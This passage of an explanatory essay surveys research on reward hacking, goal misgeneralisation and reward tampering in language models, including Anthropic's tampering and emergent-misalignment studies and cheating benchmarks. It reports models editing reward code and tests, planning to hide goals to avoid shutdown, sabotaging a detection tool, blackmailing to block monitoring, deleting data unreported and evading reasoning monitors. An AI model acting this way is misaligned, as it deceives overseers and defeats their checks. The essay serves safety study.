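More varied training can cover more situations, and Shah and colleagues confirmed that it works in CoinRun. But designers have to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. Once the pandemic began, it might keep booking restaurants and try to talk her out of video calls. Nobody would have thought to include a pandemic in its training. Another option is for the agent to consider several possible goals and ask a person which one is intended. Armstrong and colleagues' method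 found two candidate goals for CoinRun and had a person choose between two pictures, after which the agent collected the moved coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so others can't easily check the result.

### Whether language models learn the intended goal

Some researchers expect systems built on language models to do better than the CoinRun agent, which learned everything it knew from one game. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about honesty, helpfulness and what people mean by their requests. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, assumes that developers will build powerful AI by pretraining a model on text and then using human feedback to teach it to follow directions within ethical limits. Such a model may learn the intended goal rather than a crude substitute because it already has the relevant concepts.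 In the mixture example, pretraining could make the coin-seeker the more common policy at the start, and training would then increase the coin-seeker's advantage instead.

A November 2025 blog post by agarriga, *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, claims that as developers have applied more reinforcement learning, their models have become better at following their intentions. agarriga finds the models "really nice and somewhat naive" and hard to make dishonest by prompting alone, but isn't fully convinced of the thesis. This is evidence that training often teaches models roughly what their developers intended, but it comes mostly from situations similar to those in training, where the CoinRun agent also looked well behaved.

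In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of CoinRun for language models. They trained ten models on multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A, then tested them with the answers shuffled. The larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate and seldom used the shortcut, even though training gave them no reason to avoid it. This supports the optimists, but size alone didn't protect the models. Llama 3.1-8B chose option A 94 per cent of the time and got 31 per cent of the answers right, compared with 82 per cent when it was trained on shuffled answers.

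In this experiment, unlike in CoinRun, the shortcut could earn more reward than the intended behaviour. Mishra and colleagues describe solving the problem and choosing A as earning identical rewards, but this is true only of a model that makes no mistakes. A model that solves 82 per cent of the problems earns 0.82 on average by trying to solve them and 1.00 by always choosing A. Training also began with a stage in which models gave only a letter, with no written reasoning, which makes the problems harder to solve. Weaker models therefore had more to gain from the shortcut, which may partly explain why the strongest ones resisted it. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

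Some models could still solve the problems but stopped using their solutions to choose an answer. After biased training, Qwen2.5-3B often reached the right number in its reasoning and then picked the wrong option. A language model judge found this in 66 per cent of the test answers, and a simpler check that compared numbers found it in 19 per cent, so the true rate is uncertain. The preference for option A also spread to other subjects. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 72 to 80 per cent of 50 general-knowledge questions, up from 24 to 32 per cent. On a single prompt about a moral choice, it picked the harmful option 84 per cent of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. Further training on shuffled answers removed this preference in some models, but in two of its three runs Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84 per cent of the general-knowledge questions.

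Barzdukas and colleagues show more directly that having the right knowledge isn't enough. They taught a small language model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those rose from 40 to 63 per cent, while accuracy on identical questions labelled B fell from 40 per cent to zero. The model still knew the answers, but training had selected Alice, who refused questions labelled B. In another version, a model trained on tasks dated 2025 and then 2026 still performed poorly on tasks dated 2027, so regular retraining didn't prevent poor performance on later tasks. The researchers built these models to fail, so the results show that such failures are possible but don't show that ordinary training produces them.

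Concepts from pretraining can also lead a model to generalize a bad lesson beyond its training examples. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models trained on a narrow set of examples, such as harmful advice or even unpopular aesthetic preferences, became misaligned much more broadly. In the harmful-advice experiments the examples were bad, so the results don't show what a model would have learned from a correct reward.

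A capable model might also leave its training distribution even if its surroundings stay the same. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* argues that when a model starts to reason explicitly about what it wants, it is in a context its training may not have covered. That reasoning might lead it to abandon its good habits from ordinary conversations, or to conclude that those habits are what it wants.

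Researchers designed most of the experiments so far to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the results provide little evidence of how likely it is in practice. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring that likelihood by changing features that never varied in training, one at a time, and counting how many changes make the agent pursue the wrong goal.

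## The reward-tampering experiment and whether trained agents want reward

The CoinRun agent was rewarded for coins but learned to run right. Training might also produce an agent that wants the reward signal itself and would abandon the task to get it. Dewey and Cohen expect this of advanced agents, but the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that it is unlikely. The essay drew strong objections, and two years later an experiment at the AI company Anthropic produced some evidence for each side.

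### Turner's argument

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. A reward optimiser would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over a pizza that gives no pleasure. The definition is about choices, so an agent can satisfy it without representing reward anywhere in its network.

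Turner limits his argument to algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO. Suppose someone enjoys going out for pizza with friends. The reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to the outing, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "I've ordered, so I should get out my wallet". It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having such thoughts. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something an agent must enjoy.

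Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, and the robot works out what the button does. Turner asks why the robot would want to press it. Training has strengthened the robot's habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up. Pressing the button would change those habits, and nothing in its training has made it want to change them.

The REINFORCE formula supports him as long as the robot hardly ever tries the button. Say a single weight controls the choice, as in the bin-tipping example, and the robot earns 1 for cleaning and 10 for pressing the button. If it presses with probability $p$, an episode changes the weight on average by

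$$\alpha\,p\,(1-p)\,(10-1)$$

With a learning rate of 1 and $p = 0.5$, the average change is 2.25, and the robot soon does little but press the button. If $p$ is one in a million, the average change is 0.000009, and there is a 99 per cent chance that the robot won't press the button at all in 10,000 episodes. Turner accepts that a robot that bumps into the button early in training will learn to press it. He advises designers to keep the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

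Turner disputes the common argument that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects agents for high reward. By the same reasoning, he says, people would want above all to pass on their genes. He also points out that selecting for reward selects equally for everything that goes with it. Suppose an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things, so an agent that wants reward has no advantage over one that likes red.

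Turner also thinks that an agent with other aims would avoid becoming a reward optimiser. If the robot cares about tidying up and understands its own training, it can predict that pressing the button will make it care about the button instead. It would then tidy less, so it leaves the button alone, much as someone who loves his dog might refuse an addictive drug that would lead him to neglect it. This is reassuring only if the robot's aims are already good, because the same foresight would give it a reason to resist its designers' attempts to correct them.

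Turner concludes that designers should stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise, and instead ask which rewards build good habits of thought. He accepts that some people value reward for its own sake and expects capable agents to value it too, but only as a secondary concern.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, who led the work on the simulated backflip, replied in the comments. He argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform one of trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour it. He granted that no theorem guarantees this, but considered a policy's higher score a strong reason to expect training to produce it. He gave little weight to the fact that most people don't live for reward, because he thinks human brains do much more than learn from reward.

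The disagreement depends largely on how reward differs from task success during training. Turner's example of the red object assumes that the agent is rewarded exactly when it reaches the goal. Suppose instead that on 2 tasks in 100, a grader mistakenly rewards an answer that looks right instead of the correct one. An agent that always does the task earns 0.98 on average, while one that always gives the answer the grader rewards earns 1.00. The agent doesn't need to make a rare discovery to encounter this difference, because it occurs throughout training. Christiano said that limited exploration could protect the task-doing agent only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

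Another commenter drew a distinction that seems right. Turner's view is plausible if the reward is accurate except when the agent seizes control of it, but less plausible if the reward is slightly wrong everywhere, as it is when people rate answers and an agent can nearly always do a little better by thinking about the rater. Even then, training could produce an agent that does most tasks honestly and has learned a few tricks for the others. Such an agent would score as well as one that thinks about the rater, at least on the kinds of task it has practised.

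Turner answered Christiano with the example of an agent that has often received a reward of 1 for raspberries and knows that a blueberry at the end of a maze would bring a reward of 100. The agent can also predict that eating the blueberry would retrain it to want blueberries, so it stays out of the maze. A critic replied that an agent able to predict its own retraining can also predict the reward, and that a sensible planner would get the blueberry. He was willing to bet that EfficientZero, an existing algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, would do so.

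Steven Byrnes took a position between them. He thought an agent might well avoid the maze if its learned estimate of value favours raspberries, but he would have weakened Turner's claim from "the agent won't try to maximise reward" to "the agent won't necessarily try". The weaker claim is easier to defend and still refutes the argument that reinforcement learning produces reward optimisers by definition.

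### Simple training, complicated agents

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objects that a simple training algorithm can produce a network that itself plans for reward. In his example, only one of two levers gives reward. REINFORCE can train a network with no inputs to always pull the left one. If someone then swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling left until further training slowly undoes the habit. But a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input can learn to adapt. After training on many swaps, it changes levers when it fails repeatedly, even though its weights are now frozen.

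Such a network has to approximate a short calculation. Suppose the good lever pays out 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent, and the odds that somebody has just swapped them are 1 to 999. Each failure is four times as likely if there has been a swap. After five failures in a row, the odds of a swap are 1,024 to 999, so the other lever is now more likely to pay out. REINFORCE favours networks that behave as if they performed this calculation, because they collect more reward, though the algorithm itself does not contain it.

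This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a simple algorithm can't produce agents that plan for reward. It doesn't show that such agents would give up a task for reward, because the task in this game is to pull the lever that gives reward. Agents that see past rewards also don't always use them, as Shah and colleagues found with the misleading guide. Gwern has also made the stronger claim that language models do optimise reward and that this explains their reward hacking. In his fuller argument, he says more cautiously that the result depends on the environment, the amount of training and other details.

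Cohen gave a different answer in his interview with Hear This Idea. He imagines an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. It must work out what counts as success in each game, so it has to treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal. Cohen calls any observation the algorithm treats this way reward. The agent can then interfere with that observation. He also finds it implausible that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to.

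Cohen thinks that part of the dispute is about words. He might say that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, while someone else says that it just wants to win. He prefers his wording because it draws attention to the strong initial bias a program would need to end up this way. His argument is most convincing for agents that have to discover their goals, whereas a language model can read its task in the prompt. Cohen would still extend the argument to an assistant that treats a user's "perfect, that's great" as its sign of success, since it could have a reason to tamper with the microphone that picks up those words.

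Cohen adds that an algorithm with a learned model of the world can test policies in situations that have never happened. He uses this to explain why reinforcement learning may pursue its target more effectively than evolution did, but it also weakens Turner's point about exploration. A robot that practises in its own simulations could discover the button's value without touching it.

Another reply is that researchers might select for algorithms that produce reward optimisers, even if current methods don't. They judge a new method largely by how much reward its policies collect, and they keep the methods that do best. The blogger who made this point predicted that Dreamer, an algorithm its developers had tuned hard for performance, would produce something closer to a reward maximiser in a maze game than the agents Langosco and colleagues trained. Turner replied that he had considered this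 pressure and thought it was probably too weak. Its effect also depends on the benchmarks, because if the only way to score highly is to do the task, selecting for high scores will produce methods that are good at the task.

### From flattery to editing the reward

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether a language model that learns easy forms of specification gaming will go on to tamper with its reward. They built a series of environments, each of which called for more blatant misbehaviour than the last:

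1. The prompt reveals a user's political views, and the model earns reward for agreeing with them.
2. The model comments on a user's work, such as a poem, and earns more for undeserved praise.
3. The model has to complete a checklist of tasks kept in a file. It can earn the reward by editing the file so that unfinished tasks look finished, and the prompt nudges it in that direction.
4. The model can again edit the file that determines its score, but this time its instructions tell it not to.
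5. The model can edit what the prompt presents as the code for its own training, including the file that computes its reward. A note says that nobody should modify this file.

The researchers trained the model on the first four environments and used the fifth only to evaluate it, so they never rewarded it for editing the reward function. The fifth environment contained tests that would catch such an edit unless the model changed the tests as well.

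In 32,768 attempts, the fully trained model edited its reward 45 times. In 7 of those cases it also altered the tests so that they wouldn't catch the change. A version trained only to be helpful never edited its reward in 100,000 attempts. Retraining the gaming model to behave well in the early environments made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it. Adding ordinary harmlessness training to the series didn't prevent tampering either.

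Denison and colleagues emphasise that the behaviour appeared at all. The trained model tampered about once in 730 attempts. The helpful-only model never tampered in roughly 100,000 attempts, though at the same rate it would have done so about 137 times. That result is hard to reconcile with a true rate above roughly 3 in 100,000. Training on flattery and doctored checklists therefore seems to have made tampering at least forty times as likely, although nobody had trained the model to tamper.

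Turner reads the same result as support for his prediction, because the model could see that it could rewrite its reward and almost never did. He puts the count at 8 in 33,000, which matches neither figure in the paper, though it is close to the 7 cases in which the model also altered the tests. The discrepancy doesn't affect his conclusion. A model that leaves its reward alone in more than 99.8 per cent of attempts doesn't reliably choose reward over the task, so it isn't a reward optimiser by his definition.

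But Turner's argument about the button also relied on the agent hardly ever pressing it. At the rate Denison and colleagues measured, 10,000 episodes would include about 14 edits. If the reward file were real and unprotected, each edit could earn the maximum score, and training would make the next one more likely. The researchers didn't continue training in the fifth environment, so nobody knows how frequent the edits would have become. The result supports Turner's view of the model they had, but gives a reason to worry about how further training could have changed it.

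The edits also don't show why the model made them. The earlier environments had taught it to change files that determined its score, and that habit could carry over to the reward file even if the model didn't want reward. The rate comes from a 2024 model in an artificial series of environments that the researchers designed to encourage gaming, so it is a poor guide to how often current models would tamper.

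### Turner's revision

When language models became known for cheating on coding tasks, people began asking Turner whether this had proved him wrong. He answered in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (Turner, 2025). He says that critics had used "reward hacking" to mean both specification gaming, such as writing a test's expected answers into the code, and reward optimisation, in which a model tries to increase its reward for its own sake, perhaps by searching for the exact output that its reward model scores highest. Turner's 2022 essay was about reward optimisers, and he says that what people have observed is almost entirely specification gaming. He admits that he nearly made the same mistake and had drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had failed.

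*Confusion around the term reward hacking* instead divides the term into *misspecified-reward exploitation*, where training reinforces bad behaviour that the reward function scores highly, and *task gaming*, where a model cheats on a task set in its prompt. GPT-4o's flattery was misspecified-reward exploitation, because the model wasn't cheating on any task its users had set. A model that cheats in a way its training never rewarded is only task gaming. Putting a model's behaviour in either category doesn't establish whether the model wants reward.

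Turner's distinction can be hard to apply. A reader mentioned a model that was asked to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it showed zero seconds. The reader thought this looked more like an attack on the reward than a loophole in the task. Another replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera. Everitt and colleagues would still call this tampering, because they count tampering with the reward function's inputs. So the claim that models have only gamed specifications depends partly on whether a timer counts as part of the reward mechanism.

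The essay also withdraws one of Turner's earlier arguments. In 2022 he argued that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent began seeking it early in training, when it wouldn't yet know what reward was. People come to love their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But pretraining exposes a language model to text about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. From the first episode, the model may reason about what would score well, and training can then strengthen that habit. In the button example, pretraining raises $p$ well above one in a million.

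Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than he once did, for two further reasons. Models may have learned from their training text that clever AIs chase reward, and may act that way once they see themselves as clever AIs. He has also found language models easier to steer than he expected, and thinks a developer could probably make one prioritise reward just by telling it to. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimiser spontaneously.

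Some of his readers think the distinction is less important than he believes. One suggested that OpenAI's o3 model wants to "solve the task", but that its idea of solving the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, and can include tampering with tests. This reader doubted that o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could, yet thought the trend could make reinforcement learning unsafe for much the same reasons. Figures in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggest that misunderstood instructions don't explain all the cheating. On one task the rate of reward hacking was 80 per cent. It was the same when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and 95 per cent when the prompt included a request to use only the methods the designer had probably intended.

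Another reader asked what developers should do differently if they had a true reward optimiser, since a deployed model normally has no reward signal to overwrite. The reply was that developers would worry less about the model learning an unintended goal and much more about protecting the reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats this protection as a separate task from writing a better reward function, as Leike and colleagues do.

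### A test for reward optimisers

Turner's later essay states what would prove him wrong. A peer-reviewed paper, a major technical report from an AI laboratory or a credible replication would have to describe a system that meets three conditions:

- When it has a clear choice, it takes a higher reward signal without the task over the task without a higher signal, more than 70 per cent of the time and across varied tasks.
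- It learned to do this from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

The last condition makes the test stricter than the 2022 definition. Taken literally, that definition covers a robot that reliably tips over bins and vacuums up the paper, because it chooses reward over a clean office. Turner also makes a separate prediction about cause, which would be wrong only if such a system appeared and further evidence showed that reinforcement learning, rather than stories about misbehaving AIs, had produced the behaviour.

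As of December 2026, no published result appears to meet the test. The closest is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, in which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that versions of o3 from partway through its training often did what they believed a grader rewarded rather than what users or developers wanted. That is reward-seeking, but the measurement doesn't require a model to interfere with the reward signal, and it can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants approval for some further purpose.

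Other results are even weaker evidence that trained agents want reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* found that models inflated their grades when those grades set their own reward. This is close to controlling the reward signal, but training directly rewarded the models for outputting high grades, so they could learn to do it by trial and error. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned many ways to cheat and a slight preference for using them. It sometimes found new tricks in unfamiliar environments, but generally pursued reward only when it was fairly easy to get. This resembles the collection of habits Turner expects more than a general desire for reward.

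Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave small agents a button very like Turner's. The agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a grid. They also received reward for relieving three simulated needs, which grew over time, and pressing the button reset all three to zero. The first press was worth up to 0.75. Each later press only restored the reward lost as the needs grew since the previous press, so pressing could never earn more than 0.75 in total. Reaching the goal in 17 of the 640 available steps was worth about 0.98. The best policy in Metoyer's calculations pressed the button once or twice and still went to the goal.

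Only 2 of 80 PPO training runs with the button learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The agents' behaviour stayed close to random, and they got less reward than they could have. They weren't reward optimisers by Turner's definition, which requires an agent to get a lot of reward. They were more like the robot that bumps into the button early in training, and the results support Turner's advice to keep the button out of reach. The results also show that a reward channel within reach can ruin training even if the agent has no desire for reward and tampering isn't the best way to get it. When Metoyer subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each press, every run learned the task.

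## Anthropic's coding environments and the effects of rewarded cheating

A flawed reward can also make an agent worse in ways that earn it no reward. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an example in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a language model in coding environments from the company's production training, which set programming tasks and score the model's work automatically. The environments had loopholes that let the model score well without completing the tasks.

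### What the model learned besides cheating

According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it on the programming tasks. The hints have the same effect as the robot's early bumps into the button in Turner's example, because they lead the model to try the cheats.

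The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to share its developers' aims. In one sample that Anthropic published, someone asks the model about its goals. In its private reasoning, the model says its real goal is to hack Anthropic's servers, decides that admitting this would get it shut down, and plans to claim that it wants to help people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Anthropic says nobody trained or instructed the model to deceive.

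The cleaning robot that left the bin alone also had a flawed reward, but it happened to learn something better than what was rewarded, while Anthropic's model learned something worse. The model was rewarded for passing programming tasks by any means. Sabotaging a detection tool did nothing to help it pass them, so a desire for reward doesn't easily explain the sabotage.

Anthropic then tried to repair the model with ordinary training on human feedback. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned on programming tasks, so chat-only tests would have missed the problem.

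The hints leave some doubt about where the bad behaviour came from. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that Anthropic's preparation included synthetic documents, one set of which associated reward hacking with misalignment. This set left the model's initial behaviour unchanged only if about 1 training document in 100 described reward hacking. A sceptic could suspect that such documents taught the model to connect cheating with worse behaviour.

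Jose and Stastny's own experiment makes this less likely. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted at the loopholes, but the model saw no special documents. They averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague to expand its role. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

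### Why cheating might spread

One explanation for the spread is that the model learns what kind of agent it is from what it is rewarded for. Its pretraining text describes many kinds of people, and those who cheat at work also tend to lie and cover things up. Training that reinforces cheating would therefore also reinforce the other traits that go with it. Barzdukas and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded correct answers and the model took on all of Alice's habits, including her refusals.

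Suppose a model starts out behaving like a devious character in 5 per cent of episodes and a conscientious one in 95 per cent. Its instructions don't mention cheating. The devious character cheats half the time and the conscientious one cheats once in 100 episodes. If only cheating earns reward, the share of rewarded episodes that come from the devious character is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 0.72$$

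Training therefore mostly reinforces the devious character. If the instructions forbid cheating, the devious character might still cheat in 40 per cent of its episodes and the conscientious one in only one in 1,000. The devious character then accounts for 95 per cent of the rewarded episodes. If the instructions allow cheating and both characters cheat 90 per cent of the time, the devious share stays at its original 5 per cent, and training favours neither character.

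A real network doesn't contain two distinct characters, and the percentages are invented, but Jose and Stastny found good evidence for the general idea. They trained Llama on about 19,000 synthetic documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, then trained it to cheat on the coding problems. The resulting model judged actions by their consequences significantly more often when answering ethical questions, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. Learning to cheat without the documents made no meaningful difference to its ethical answers, and the documents alone made little. The model seems to have acquired the trait because it had learned to associate it with cheats.

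### Permission to cheat

If this explanation is right, developers could stop the spread by changing what cheating implies about the model. *Inoculation prompting* does this by telling the model in its training instructions that the cheat is acceptable. The tasks, loopholes and reward function stay the same, and developers leave that statement out when they later use the model.

Anthropic found that permission to cheat greatly reduced the misaligned behaviour, while strict warnings against cheating produced much more of it, as one would expect from the example with two characters. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses the technique when training Claude, as a backstop for cheats the company fails to notice. In one version of the prompt in their replication, Jose and Stastny told Llama that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour. Llama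 still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

These results contradict the second step of the argument against fixed rewards if that step means that reward alone determines what a model learns. In the REINFORCE formula, the instructions are part of the state $s_t$, so the update raises the probability of cheating *given those instructions*. It therefore reinforces doing what the instructions allow when they permit cheating, but reinforces disobedience when they warn against it, even though the reward function gives both the same score.

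This gives developers some control that the argument leaves out. They can't always write a reward without loopholes, but they can influence what a model learns from exploiting one. This control doesn't give them any assurance, because two models can earn the same reward by cheating in the same way and still behave very differently elsewhere. A high score is therefore even weaker evidence of a model's character than the argument implies.

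The technique also has practical limits. The model still learns to cheat, perhaps faster than it otherwise would, and developers have to correct that separately. Satvik Golechha, Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute reproduced some of the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour, but found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

Jose and Stastny tried to give the permission in advance, so that it would still protect a model during later training outside its developers' control. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model seemed convinced, as it described reward hacking favourably, defended this view in debate and judged its own cheating more kindly. But after it learned to cheat on the coding problems, it was more misaligned than models that hadn't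 read the documents. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without them. If the documents had no effect, the chance of those four runs getting the four highest scores would be 1 in 126.

Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents, which were meant to make reward hacking look harmless, strengthened the model's association between reward hacking and misalignment. They tested only one model and used little text by the standards of pretraining, so a larger or better-designed set of documents might work. Still, the model's stated opinion of cheating poorly predicted how cheating would affect it.

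### Misbehaviour that depends on the prompt

Inoculation may also hide some misbehaviour instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code under instructions that described it as a malicious, evil assistant. Earlier work had shown that this stops the bad behaviour from spreading to ordinary questions, and the model did seem well behaved without any special instructions. But it gave misaligned answers when instructed to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original model did not.

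In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with many ordinary ones. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31 per cent of tests that used the same answer format as the biographical examples. They then repeated the training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. In nine of ten runs, this largely removed the problem when the test omitted the instruction. When the test included it, the model called itself Hitler nearly every time. The model also did so at a substantial rate when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters, apparently because it had learned to respond to the instruction's wording more than its meaning.

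Anthropic's training differs from these experiments in two ways that probably help. The model learned from its own attempts instead of answers written by others, and it reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences with models trained to give obviously false answers to trivia questions. When unrelated questions came with the inoculation prompt, about 12 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned if it had learned from its own false answers, compared with about 22 per cent if it had learned from another model's. After it learned from its own answers, prompts with similar or opposite wording no longer had any effect. Learning from its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training reduced the problem without removing it. None of these tests used reinforcement learning, so it remains uncertain how much hidden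 misbehaviour inoculation leaves in a model like Claude.

Other remedies have the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.5 per cent of standard questions, but to 22 per cent when asked to format its answers as Python code. Anthropic's model, which behaved well in conversation but not on programming tasks, fits this pattern. To find out whether a remedy worked, developers have to test the model in conditions that resemble the original bad training.

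### How common specification gaming is

Many developers train models to reason by rewarding answers that a program can check, and this seems to make specification gaming more common. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. For example:

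- A customer service agent can withhold the link for rating its performance from customers who are angry.
- An agent that has to summarise several articles finds that one file is empty, and can invent a summary that will pass an automatic check.
- An email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing it with a better one.
- A sales agent can reach its quota by recording sales that don't count.

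The other four are two sets of coding problems with an incorrect test and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Every leading model they tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 least often.

To isolate the effect of training, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 per cent, so a model that had gamed 10 per cent of its tasks would now game 13 to 27 per cent. On average the rate quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43 per cent in the others, which suggests that the models partly learned to game on coding tasks and then did so elsewhere. Part of the increase may reflect ability, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings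 to cheat.

More reasoning effort slightly increased gaming overall, though the effect varied between settings. Telling the models not to use a particular exploit reduced its use in every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. Warnings can therefore help when people use a model, but users seldom know which exploit to warn against. Anthropic also found that warnings made matters worse during training.

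Those models are now old. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which is public and includes newer models. It reports how often agents from 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, gives the results for several more models, including the worst.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
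| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than specification gaming. It includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries the agent should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it. The averages also don't show how cheating varies between scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8 per cent.

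IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports much higher cheating rates on another test, CheatBench, developed by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11 per cent. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came next at 39 per cent, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok models cheated between 75 and 78 per cent of the time. Claude cheated much less than Grok on both tests, but neither test shows how often a model will cheat at work, because each covers only a particular set of tasks.

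User reports can't provide that figure either. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and nobody knows how many uninteresting successes went unreported. The complaints do show that people encounter the problem outside laboratories. Of all the complaints, 121 describe severe harm, though not necessarily from reward hacking.

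### Models that recognise tests

Gray Swan's results could mean that developers can now train out most of this behaviour. Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, so a high rate isn't an inevitable result of how a company builds its models. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so developers can't train their models on the test. Developers can close loopholes as they find them, and Anthropic can limit the damage from those it misses.

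The low rates could also mean that some models recognise a test and behave better than they otherwise would. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress signs that it suspected a test. In some cases this made the model more likely to misbehave. In the researchers' own settings, models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test, but this gives only a lower limit on how often they suspected one, because a model may notice without writing it down and developers often withhold the full reasoning.

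The model with the lowest rate, GPT-6.2 Astra, gives particular reason for caution. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety report released with the models. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. thezvi expects future versions to be aware of every evaluation unless OpenAI changes course, but that prediction goes well beyond what the system card establishes.

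A simple calculation shows how much awareness could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of its tests and never cheats on those, but cheats on the others at a rate $c$. The measured rate is then

$$m = (1 - a)\,c$$

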